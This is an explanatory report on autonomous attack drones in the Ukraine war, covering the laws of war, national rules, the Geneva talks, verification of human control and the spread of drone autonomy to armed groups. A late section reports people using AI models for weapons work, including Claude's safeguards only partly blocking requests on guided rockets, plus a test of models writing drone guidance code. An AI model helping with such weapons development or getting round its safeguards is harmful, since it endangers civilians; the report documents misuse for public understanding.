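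Grey and Segerie (2025) warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that competition creates pressure to deploy AI before testing it adequately, and that people may come to depend on it for thinking they used to do themselves. The second danger appeared on a small scale with the Patriot, when the Army trusted the machine, trained its crews less, and then needed their skill when the machine was wrong. Companies that compete to automate office work could repeat that sequence.

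*When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, warns that when machines produce recommendations faster than people can question them, human judgement risks becoming mere procedure. The warning concerns the military, but the same problem faces anyone who has to approve ten payments, diagnoses or code changes every minute.

The main difference between military and civilian use is that an army has an enemy who may try to cut the connection. A bank or hospital may lose its connection to an AI system by accident, but an opponent rarely cuts it to make the system fail. It can therefore usually have the system stop and wait when it loses contact with a person. If an army adopts the same rule for its attack drones, the other side can stop them with a jammer.

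## Laws, military rules and company policies under wartime pressure

An army cannot stop a drone that attacks without a link to its operator, so any limit on such attacks has to take effect before launch. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Older laws of war, national orders and companies' terms of use each cover part of the subject, and they bind different people.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires of autonomous weapons |
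|---|---|---|
| First additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) | Russia, Ukraine and most other states, but not the United States | Nothing specific, but its limits on attacks apply to every weapon |
| Customary law of war | All states | Much the same limits on attacks |
| Ukrainian defence ministry rules | Ukrainian forces | Reportedly, a person must verify the target at the final stage |
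| Directive 3000.09 | The US military | Senior officials must review some of these weapons before development and again before use |
| UN expert group's text of September 2026 | Nobody | Possible elements of a future agreement |
| AI companies' terms of use | Customers who accept them | Some exclude fully autonomous weapons |

### The law of armed conflict at a petrol station

The 1977 protocol places its duties on people, chiefly "those who plan or decide upon an attack". If software picks a civilian target, a court would examine the decisions of the commander who relied on it. In the Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026, Russian operators reportedly chose a petrol station and used software to find a propane tank there.

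The principle of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives, meaning objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. A petrol station that serves ordinary drivers doesn't qualify, though it might if army trucks regularly refuelled there. Russia has attacked stations across Ukraine and would need such a reason for each one. Where it had none, sending a drone to attack the station was unlawful, however well the software worked.

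Even if this station did supply army trucks, the attack would have to be proportionate. The protocol forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose the station has four propane tanks. An explosion at the one beside the queue of cars would kill eight civilians, and an explosion at any other would kill nobody. If the software is equally likely to choose each tank, the expected toll is two deaths. The planner also has to consider the flight. If one drone in ten hits a building on the way and kills three people, the expected toll is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3, or 2.1 deaths.

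The law sets no number at which harm becomes excessive. But a planner who doesn't know how often the drone crashes, or which tank it tends to choose, can't estimate the harm, so the software's error rates matter legally as well as technically.

The protocol also requires all feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm, even if the planner reasonably judged 2.1 deaths proportionate. Leaving the tank beside the queue among the possible targets would break this rule if the operators could have excluded it. Attacking by day might break it too if the station was empty at three in the morning and the attack could wait.

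Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must stop an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. A crew without a video link can do neither after launch. On one reading, the law requires only what is feasible with the weapon in use, and a crew can't recall an artillery shell either. On a stricter reading, the crew must also justify choosing a weapon it can't recall when it had an alternative. For example, a fibre-optic drone with enough range would have kept a pilot in control. The stricter reading fits the text better, because the protocol expressly requires precautions in choosing weapons and methods.

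Courts may still find it hard to punish anyone. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. Prosecutors could try to prove either against an operator who entered the coordinates of a civilian petrol station. Proving it would be much harder against a commander who sent a drone to search a road for army trucks, if its software then steered it into a bus. The state would remain responsible for any violation and might owe compensation.

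Article 36 of the protocol also requires a state, when it develops or acquires a new weapon, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review and doesn't have to publish the result. The Red Cross advises a new review when a modification alters a weapon's function. Adding software that lets a drone choose its own targets clearly does this. It is less clear whether weekly retraining does, although retraining can change which vehicles the drone mistakes for tanks.

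### Ukraine's unpublished rule

In 2025, CSIS found no definition of an autonomous weapon in Ukrainian law or policy. It found that, in practice, people decided whether to attack and could override the software, and that the military's long-term aim was to automate everything else.

Two articles from 2026 describe firmer rules. In June, Small Wars Journal reported that Ukraine's rules prohibited fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. In August, *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, said the defence ministry's rules banned fully autonomous operation and required people to verify targets "in the final stages of interception". But the same article also says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on autonomous weapons.

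Neither article identifies the order, its date or the official who signed it. Small Wars Journal was summarising New Scientist's interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drone maker who wants the rules relaxed, so both reports may come from a single source. The word "interception" suggests that the rule may have been written for interceptor drones, which Kokhanovskyy now builds. The reported ban is most likely an internal requirement, perhaps a condition that a drone must meet before the army accepts it for regular service. That would fit the absence of a public policy.

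An internal order can bind soldiers as firmly as a published law. But courts, allies and voters can't check what it covers, and the ministry can change it without telling them.

Mykhailo Fedorov told The New York Times that Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets. Those tests needed an exemption if the rule covers every attack drone, but they may have complied with it if it covers only drones in regular service. In October, soldiers interviewed for Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* still said that people made the decision to attack. They may have been describing their own units accurately, since few soldiers would have worked with the systems being tested in Crimea.

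### The argument from survival

Fedorov's disclosure came during a wider Ukrainian debate about whether a state fighting for its existence should accept limits that its attacker ignores. Opponents of such limits argue that involving a person in every strike gets more Ukrainians killed and gives an advantage to Russia, which has more soldiers and is less scrupulous.

Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that "when facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible." He expects international law always to conflict with that to some extent. He also calls the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under pressure to defer to the machine. The experiments with West Point cadets and Israeli personnel suggest he overstates this, since most participants did not simply follow the software.

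The appeal to survival is a weak legal argument. Ukraine and Russia are parties to the same protocol, which applies equally to both regardless of who started the war. Russian violations don't entitle Ukraine to attack civilians. The argument is much stronger against limits that Ukraine alone would accept, such as a requirement that a person approve every strike on a tank. The law of war contains no such requirement, and a country that had adopted one might reasonably drop it if it led to many soldiers' deaths and protected few civilians.

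Ukraine has already applied this reasoning to anti-personnel mines. In 2025 it announced that it was suspending its participation in the Ottawa Convention, which bans them and which Russia never joined. Under the convention, a state that withdraws during a war stays bound until the war ends. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which were at peace, withdrew under the normal procedure.

Ukraine's fight for survival also gives it reasons for caution. It regards many of the civilians on the roads of occupied Crimea as its own citizens, and its troops use some of the same types of vehicle as Russian troops. If the weapon misidentifies a target, it could kill the people it is meant to defend.

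### Russia's position

In papers for the Geneva talks, Russian diplomats have argued that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide for itself how to keep people in control. Russia opposes a binding treaty and a moratorium. It has also proposed defining a lethal autonomous weapon narrowly, as an unmanned device "other than ordnance" that carries out missions without any operator involvement.

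Those three words could exclude much of what both armies fly. A one-way attack drone is arguably a kind of ordnance, because the drone itself is the munition. On that reading, the Molniya that reached Zaporizhzhia without an antenna would not count as an autonomous weapon, but a reusable drone that used the same software to drop a bomb would, even though civilians would face the same danger from both.

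### American reviews and exemptions

The American Directive 3000.09 is more detailed than anything Ukraine or Russia has published. It requires any autonomous weapon that isn't exempt to pass two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The Pentagon's head of research joins them for the first review, and its head of acquisition joins them for the second.

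They have to confirm, among other things, that commanders can exercise appropriate judgement and that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commanders intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or request input from an operator. A drone that has lost its link can't request input, so to comply it must stop the attack when it reaches those limits. Lawyers must also review the weapon.

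Several kinds of weapon don't need the senior reviews. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, so the Pentagon could buy Ukrainian-style terminal guidance without those reviews. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, and the 2023 version extended this exemption to the defence of unmanned vehicles. Jammers and other weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects are exempt too. For other weapons, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need.

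Waivers are easiest to justify in a major war, when commanders are most likely to want untested weapons. The United States has not fought an opponent that jams its drones on the scale seen in Ukraine, so nobody knows how often officials would grant waivers in such a war.

The January 2023 version of the Directive remains current. In July 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster purchases of small drones but did not replace the Directive. Congress requires the Pentagon to report any change to it within 30 days, so officials would have difficulty weakening it unnoticed. But Congress has not written the Directive's reviews into law, so a later secretary could remove them.

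### The text agreed in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. In 2023 its member states told an expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Under that wording, supporters could hope for a treaty and opponents could keep open the possibility of a voluntary code. From 2024 the Dutch chair circulated successive drafts. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

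The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and adopted its report by consensus. According to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 countries had agreed. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considered the text a good enough foundation for negotiations but thought the group had made more progress than its final report reflected.

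The agreed definition covers any combination of weapons and other technology "operating together" that can choose and kill a target without an operator's intervention. An earlier draft referred to "functionally integrated" components. Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the change matters, although the chair said the meaning was essentially the same. Under the old wording, a part counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it.

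The new wording could include equipment with a much looser connection to the weapon. In a network, one sensor may find a target, a separate computer may confirm it, and the closest drone may attack. Sari points out that this combination of equipment can change from one strike to the next, so it may be impossible to list in advance.

DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield data system, illustrates the problem. It gives commanders a map and only proposes markers for it. If a drone could take its target from one of those markers and attack without an operator, DELTA might become part of an autonomous weapon. Read literally, the word "capable" in the description also covers equipment that could contribute to such an attack but never has. Ukraine might then have to review its map software under Article 36. Sari doubts that governments clearly intended this.

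China has supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its definition covers only weapons that, among other things, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and can learn and expand their functions in unexpected ways. A drone without a link to its operator cannot be stopped, but it doesn't learn in flight, so such a ban would leave it legal.

### The review conference and the General Assembly

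The convention's member states met from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the text. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026) in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. The conference never formally adopted an agenda, and delegates spent the whole week in informal talks. With one day left, Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) reported that Russia was still holding up a decision.

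The delegates agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. According to Rauf, they avoided the word "negotiate", and they dropped "prohibitions and restrictions" because Russia insisted. The talks may therefore produce a treaty, a political declaration or nothing, and any one state can block an agreement.

The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reported that about 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. A diplomat who attended said the military powers had "managed to impose many obstacles" but that a protocol was still possible. Campaigners were more pessimistic. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise found no firm commitment to rein the weapons in. The outcome does include a deadline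 for a finished agreement, which the earlier mandates lacked, but it has little force if Russia can prevent agreement by waiting.

The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, has been more favourable. In December 2023, 152 states voted for its first resolution on autonomous weapons and four, including Russia and India, voted against. A year later the vote was 166 to 3. The United States joined the opponents in 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records similar support in 2026. These resolutions aren't binding, and they call for more discussion, which is easier for states to support than giving up a weapon.

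Supporters could leave the convention and write their own treaty, as they did with cluster munitions in the Oslo Process, which produced a ban in 2008. Rauf thinks a similar attempt depends on whether the next two years bring results. Russia, Ukraine and the United States stayed out of the cluster munitions ban, and the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. If the three countries did not join a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not restrict the drones in this war, though it could make components and partners harder to find in the countries that joined.

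### AI companies and the Pentagon

AI companies can also refuse to supply software for certain uses, but most have become more willing to work with armed forces. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024. Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025.

Anthropic excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons from its work for the Pentagon, which wanted its suppliers to allow any lawful use. In February 2026 Hegseth gave the company a deadline to accept the Pentagon's terms. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, refused. He called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and said fully autonomous ones might become necessary, but he argued that current AI models were too unreliable for full autonomy.

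On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had normally reserved for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts. In March, a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the government's measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

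OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. It said the contract barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. Unlike Anthropic's similar-sounding exclusion, this limit depends on what the policy requires. Directive 3000.09 calls for appropriate human judgement but doesn't require a person to approve each strike. If the Pentagon relaxed the Directive, the contract's limit could loosen too. OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, which would make them hard to use on a weapon that has lost its connection.

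Neither company's terms have much effect on cheap drones, which run small vision models that engineers on both sides can download for free and adapt. No supplier can withdraw a model once they have downloaded it. A company's refusal has more effect on decision support at headquarters, where commanders use large models to sort reports and propose targets. Even there, the Pentagon quickly found another supplier.

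### Rules under pressure

It is hard to tell how much rules have kept people in control of Ukrainian drones, because weak software would also have kept them in control. CSIS found in 2025 that immature technology was the main reason for the lack of full autonomy on the battlefield. The Crimea tests are more informative than the years before them because the software was by then good enough to try. They suggest that the rule either didn't cover such trials or was set aside.

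The mine ban is the clearest case of a rule that gave way. Ukraine had accepted it in peacetime, when complying required little sacrifice. Google dropped its pledge under competition for customers and talent, without the pressure of a war. Anthropic kept its exclusion and accepted the loss of government business, but there is no sign that the exclusion stopped the Pentagon from doing anything.

The American order that required Patriot crews to get permission before firing, issued after the accidents of 2003, is still the best example of a rule that changed what soldiers did. It applied to a few batteries in radio contact with their superiors, and the army that issued it had lost its own people. A rule for hundreds of drone crews under jamming has none of these advantages.

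Other rules remain untested. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has published an Article 36 review of a drone that selects its own targets. No court is known to have convicted anyone for a strike in which software made the final choice. An investigation of the Zaporizhzhia deaths could be the first real test of how the protocol applies, but only if prosecutors can identify the people who programmed the flight and bring them to court.

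### Checking a limit on software

Even a treaty that every major army joined would be difficult to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles and measure launch tubes, but a drone that follows a target marked by its pilot may have the same camera and computer as one that chooses its own target. A crew could change one into the other with a software update after the inspectors left.

A treaty could ban the capability instead of its use, so that inspectors could reject any drone with recognition software and automatic steering. But this ban would cover many of the drones Ukraine now relies on, even if a pilot approves every strike, and no army at war is likely to accept it. A ban on attacks without human approval would be easier to accept but much harder to check.

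In 2013 two physicists, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposed a way to check whether a human had controlled a strike. For each strike, an army would save the video the operator saw and the command to attack. It would keep the recording secret but give an international body a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. If inspectors later asked about a strike, the army would show them the recording. If anyone had altered it since the strike, its code would no longer match the one the international body held.

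Inspectors would need surprisingly few recordings. If *q* is the share of strikes that broke the rule and they examine *n* at random, then:

*P(finding a violation) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

If 1 per cent of strikes broke the rule, reviewing 300 recordings would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. Those recordings would cover a tiny fraction of the nearly 820,000 strikes that Ukraine recorded in 2025.

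The calculation assumes that every strike has an honest recording. An army could leave out its autonomous strikes or have a soldier press a button for show. Inspectors might compare the number of recordings with the number of drones issued, but many drones never reach a target. In the FPV team Jakub Jajcay described, enemy jamming alone brought down 31 per cent of flights, so several hundred missing recordings per thousand drones would prove little. And if a drone loses its link after the pilot marks a tank, the recording at the control station can't show whether the software later switched to a bus.

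Wreckage can sometimes provide the missing evidence, as the target list in the Zaporizhzhia drones did, but only after an attack and only if investigators can read the software.

Some bans work without inspections. In 1995 the same convention's members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely, and states have largely complied. Armies lost little, because they had other ways to disable an enemy soldier. They would lose far more by giving up drones that can finish an attack despite jamming, so they would have much more reason to cheat.

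## How autonomy spreads to armed groups

A treaty on autonomous weapons would mainly restrain governments, and its inspectors would rarely be able to visit insurgents' workshops. Reports about armed groups often confuse three capabilities: flying an armed drone, flying one that jamming can't stop, and using software to follow or choose a target. Hundreds of groups have attacked with drones, and a few have drones that work despite jamming. As of late 2026, there was no known confirmed case of an armed group using a drone that followed or chose its own target.

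### Attacks by hundreds of groups

Islamic State fighters were dropping grenades from consumer quadcopters in Iraq by 2016. In *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, counts 469 non-state groups that used drones in at least one attack over the previous five years. Of these, 58 did so for the first time in 2025. The total includes gangs and local militias, and it counts each group once, however many attacks the group carried out. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) places more than 90 per cent of the attacks in the Middle East and North Africa.

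The Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, has one of the most detailed records of drone use by armed groups. Lyammouri (2026), in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, analysed 245 drone incidents there and around Lake Chad between September 2023 and July 2026. In the first, Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), which is allied with al-Qaeda, dropped explosives on a militia camp in central Mali. About ten months later, the coalition that preceded the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a mainly Tuareg separatist movement, began its own drone attacks. In June 2025 the FLA used an FPV drone carrying an anti-tank warhead to attack a convoy of Russia's Africa Corps, which supports the Malian government. Dass (2025), in *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack*, describes a wider shift among African armed groups from using drones for surveillance to using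 them for attacks.

In Colombia, ACLED's count of drone attacks rose from 38 in 2024 to 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian. The defence ministry's count rose from 61 to 333. In Mexico, the army counted 260 attacks with bomb-dropping drones in the first seven and a half months of 2023, most of them in territory that drug cartels were fighting over.

Such figures differ partly because of how ACLED counts. Its report on Myanmar explains that it records several strikes on one place in one day as a single event, and strikes during a firefight as part of the battle (ACLED, 2025). Its figures therefore understate how often groups use drones where fighting is heaviest. Myanmar's resistance groups, for example, have flown armed drones throughout their war with the military government, and said in April 2024 that they had sent 29 against targets in the capital.

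Counts of drone attacks also depend on definitions. ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, reports nearly 60 drone attacks by insurgents in all of Africa in 2025, while Lyammouri's total for only seven West and Central African countries averages about 86 a year.

Drones killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan in 2025, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026), which cites ACLED. Deaths rose sevenfold in a year while attacks rose by 81 per cent, so the average attack killed almost four times as many people. These figures include attacks by both the army and its opponent, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF). ACLED says the RSF gets drones through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates, which denies arming it. The RSF's drones are therefore poor evidence of what a group without a state supplier could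 do.

### Drones that jamming cannot stop

Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed movement in Lebanon, has made the most effective use of fibre-optic drones outside Ukraine. The Insider calls them Hezbollah's main means of countering Israeli forces in southern Lebanon, and reports that more than half of 33 incidents with Israeli military casualties between March and July 2026 involved FPV drones. FPV drones caused most Israeli military deaths in Lebanon between the April ceasefire and mid-June, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Hezbollah's Pivot to FPV Drones Requires Israeli Overmatch*.

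According to the *Special Report* by the Alma Center, an Israeli research organisation, Hezbollah launched more than 80 explosive drones over several weeks that spring, and about 15 of them, or 19 per cent, hit their targets. A Ukrainian battalion commander had estimated that a working fibre-optic drone has about a 50 per cent chance of hitting. Hezbollah's crews had less practice, but the lower rate may also reflect radio-controlled or faulty drones in the Israeli count.

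Specialists first documented Russian fibre-optic drones in March 2024. Lyammouri dates the FLA's fibre-optic drones to July 2025, 16 months later, although part of the evidence is indirect. In April 2026, two FLA drones reached a Malian army position that reportedly had a jammer, and one exploded. Lyammouri infers that the drones used a cable or some other way to avoid jamming.

These drones aren't autonomous. The cable removes one of a group's main reasons to want terminal guidance, as it did for many Ukrainian units in 2025.

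### Reports that sound like autonomy

In March 2026 the FLA sent about 25 drones against a military camp at Gao airport in northern Mali, and many observers called it a swarm. Lyammouri also uses the word, but notes that NATO's definition requires the drones to communicate and act autonomously. The Gao attack didn't meet that definition, because 18 pilots flew the drones. A Russian air-defence system reportedly shot down 12, and satellite pictures from the next day showed no major damage.

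Lyammouri also describes FLA videos in which operators adjust "the lock" after a first hit to strike a target moving to cover. "The lock" could refer to tracking software like that on Ukrainian drones, but Lyammouri identifies no such software and cites the videos as evidence of the pilots' skill. The armed drones that a UN panel described in Libya don't settle whether autonomy has spread to armed groups either, because the forces using them fought for the government in Tripoli.

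The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no group has tried. Edited videos rarely show whether a pilot or software steered the last 200 metres, and few investigators collect wreckage in northern Mali. In Zaporizhzhia, by contrast, experts had several unexploded drones to examine.

Armed groups have needed autonomy less than the armies in Ukraine have. Defenders used a counter-drone system in only ten of Lyammouri's 245 incidents. If nobody jams the link, a pilot can usually fly an ordinary drone to the target, so terminal guidance mainly improves accuracy.

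### What groups can buy, copy or capture

Recognition software runs on a computer that is easy to get. Ruberry reports that the Nvidia module in Russia's autonomous drones is available through resale markets. Russia had to get enough modules for a series of drones despite years of sanctions. An armed group might need only a few dozen, and many governments watch such groups less closely than they watch Russia.

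Much of the knowledge needed to make drones autonomous is public. University researchers publish methods for tracking objects and navigating by camera because rescue teams, farmers and film crews need them too. Footage is also easy to find, since the Russian and Ukrainian armies post thousands of strike videos. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russia-based team that trained recognition software on Ukrainian combat footage it had collected online.

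People can carry drone skills from one conflict to another. In 2025, journalists reported that Mexican intelligence had warned Ukraine that cartel members had joined its foreign volunteers to learn to fly FPV drones. Ukraine's security service opened an investigation, but the number of such recruits, if any, isn't public. Armed groups also learn from one another. According to ADF Magazine, both al-Shabaab and the Islamic State's branch in Somalia have worked with Yemen's Houthi movement to develop drones. Lyammouri finds that one Sahelian group may now adopt a capability as little as two months after another, a shorter delay than before.

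Someone who captures a drone can get finished software from it, but only if they can use it. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to prevent this, but *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the Russian module from Zaporizhzhia was readable. An armed group that recovered such a drone could also have studied its code.

Encryption protects a drone's software from anyone who finds the drone, but not from hackers who break into its manufacturer. Anthropic describes Russian-speaking hackers, apparently working for the state, who stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and then spent several days working out how it was built. Few armed groups have hackers this skilled, but they might buy or be given what a state has stolen.

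Even imperfect encryption can be worthwhile, because recognition software goes out of date. If a group needs a year to copy a model that its makers replace every month, the group will have software built to recognize last year's camouflage. Terminal guidance goes out of date more slowly, because it follows whatever the pilot marks.

### What is harder to copy

Before the mass launch at Gao, the FLA had to train pilots and replace the drones they crashed. Lyammouri estimates that this took about 8,600 hours of training and 180 practice drones, or almost 480 hours and ten drones per pilot, and that a wider team of about 54 people supported the pilots. Lyammouri based the estimate on Ukrainian training data, adjusted for heat, dust, access to simulators and other Sahelian conditions. Nobody observed the training itself, so the figures are only a guide to its likely scale.

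Terminal guidance could shorten training for armed groups' pilots, as it has in Ukraine, but the groups would still need people to scout, prepare warheads, charge batteries and repair damage.

Lyammouri thinks a shortage of drones holds these groups back more than a lack of skill does. When the FLA and JNIM attacked the city of Kidal in April 2026, the FLA published video of only four drone strikes. JNIM mostly drops explosives from its drones, partly because it can then reuse them.

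This shortage gives groups a reason to want guidance even where nobody jams their drones. If a group gets 100 FPV drones a year and 15 per cent of them hit, software that doubled the hit rate would add 15 hits, as many as another 100 drones would. An army with a large budget can order those extra drones, but a group without a state sponsor may not be able to.

Testing is another obstacle. Software trained to recognise Russian tanks in Ukrainian fields may do badly in the desert, where soldiers, rebels and traders all drive the same pickup trucks. A group would need labelled pictures of local vehicles and enough drones to find out when the software fails, and each failed test would use up part of its small stock.

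These obstacles protect people less if a group doesn't mind whom it kills. An army needs software that can tell a military truck from a bus, partly because a mistake may kill its own soldiers. A group that means to attack a crowd doesn't need to make that distinction, though it still needs a working drone. Groups that hold territory or depend on local support have more reason to avoid mistakes.

### Capacity or open technology

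Political scientists disagree about how much such obstacles matter. Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), holds that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on its cost and on how much an organisation has to change to use it. A cheap method can therefore spread slowly if it requires a lot of change. Suicide bombing, one of his examples, costs little, but many older groups with settled habits and structures never adopted it.

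Kerry Chávez and Ori Swed, who have collected data on drone use by violent non-state groups, also use a group's resources and organisation to explain whether it adopts drones. But they pointed out in 2023 that stronger forces sometimes imitate weaker ones. Russian and Ukrainian soldiers who began fighting with consumer quadcopters were copying what insurgents had done years earlier.

Audrey Kurth Cronin puts more weight on the technology. In *Power to the People* (2020), she argues that governments once developed most advanced weapons in closed programmes, but companies and hobbyists now develop many useful technologies in the open. Small groups can buy these and put them to violent uses their inventors never intended. Her historical examples are dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle, which spread widely because they were cheap, simple, portable and effective.

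ACLED's count of 469 groups supports Cronin's argument, at least for simple drones, because hundreds of gangs and militias are unlikely to all have unusual organisational talent. The record in the Sahel fits Horowitz's argument better. JNIM and the FLA fight in the same country, and both can buy consumer drones. JNIM started earlier and attacks more often, but Lyammouri finds that it has demonstrated nothing new for over a year. The FLA, which has the only publicly acknowledged drone unit among the Sahel's armed groups, overtook it. This comparison isn't conclusive, because JNIM may have decided that reusable drones suit its small stock better.

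Autonomy may fit both theories, because making the software is much harder than using it. Developers need labelled images, engineers, test flights and regular updates, which take the kind of organisation Horowitz describes. Once somebody else has done that work, an armed group needs only a short course and a finished module, which can cost less than $100 in Ukraine. Guidance could then spread as quickly as Cronin would expect.

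The first groups to use it will therefore probably be those whose state sponsor can supply finished drones. Hezbollah and the Houthis, which both receive Iranian weapons, are better placed than JNIM or a Colombian guerrilla front. A group could also buy modules diverted from the war in Ukraine, where both armies now use them in large numbers.

### AI models as engineering help

AI models could reduce the difference between groups that develop autonomous weapons and groups that only use them by doing some of the engineering. Anthropic describes six cases in which people used its Claude models for weapons work or related intelligence and procurement. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The company says it banned the accounts it could link to the weapons developers.

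In one Russian case, a small team, probably freelancers, set out in May 2026 to build a swarm of FPV drones. They designed the onboard software to select targets, including people, and detonate the warhead without human approval. The team tested its code in simulation and loaded parts of it onto electronic boards, but Anthropic doesn't report any flights. The members claimed to have Russian state funding. Anthropic couldn't verify this and concluded that they were not a state organisation.

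This is the closest public example of people outside a government developing a target-choosing drone, though they worked on the side of a state at war. Poda (2026) discusses Anthropic's findings in *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine*, a November article in The Counteroffensive. The article's introduction says that Russian operators are handing "their entire espionage and weapons workflows" to AI agents. That exaggerates how much the drone team handed over, since its members had relevant skills and worked on the hardware themselves.

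The Yemeni case involved guided rockets and missiles. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* infers from context that the users belonged to the Houthi movement, which Anthropic doesn't name. Claude's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. They test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned them, they had simulation tools that worked without Claude.

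The people in the weapons-development cases already had expertise and hardware, so the cases show AI speeding up existing programmes, not creating programmes from nothing. These are also only the cases that Anthropic noticed, and it can't see what people do with models that run on their own computers.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested how much models can do by themselves. In one test, each model wrote software to guide a simulated drone into a vehicle that an operator had already marked, and could revise its code between 12 practice flights. The best model hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80 per cent of flights, a moving one on 47 per cent, and a dull-coloured car on 8 per cent. No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys.

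Camouflage and decoys are normal at the front, so these models could not have replaced a Ukrainian maker of guidance systems. But the models worked without the internet, ready-made software or a human engineer to correct them. A real developer would have all three, so the company regards the results as a minimum. It adds that a shortage of materials and manufacturing equipment will remain an important constraint for now.

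The drone tests included one open-weight model, which users can download and run without supervision. It hit the parked car on 15 per cent of flights. Across all nine versions of the test, it hit the target on 1.6 per cent of flights, compared with 20 per cent for the best Claude model. This gap gives governments some time, but Anthropic expects it to close. Independent tests would be more persuasive, because Anthropic competes with developers of open-weight models and favours tighter controls on chips.

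### Controls on sales

Sales controls have a poor record against small drones. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, suspended business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept using its aircraft. Buyers have also got around controls on Nvidia's modules through resale.

Controls can still delay supplies and raise prices, but they hurt armies more than armed groups. If a control tripled the price of a $300 computer module, an army that equips 10,000 drones a month would pay an extra $6 million a month, while a group that wants 50 modules would pay an extra $30,000 once. Tighter controls would also burden the factories, universities and farms that buy the same computers for ordinary work.

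Restrictions work better where there are few suppliers. Only a few states can provide large long-range drones like those in Sudan, and other governments can put pressure on those states. For now, the same is true of finished guidance modules. A rule requiring these drones and modules to be tracked from the factory to a military unit would burden civilian buyers far less than one that covers every small computer.

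Ukraine will face this problem on a large scale when the war ends and demand suddenly falls. It has hundreds of drone companies, hundreds of thousands of trained soldiers and a large stock of weapons. Buying back surplus modules and giving engineers other work could do more to slow the spread than another list of banned components.

### Safeguards in drones and AI models

Drone makers can program their aircraft not to fly near airports, prisons or other sensitive places. This stops careless owners, but it doesn't affect FPV drones that people assemble from separate parts. Companies can also loosen these limits, as DJI did in January 2025 when it replaced most of its automatic flight restrictions in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss.

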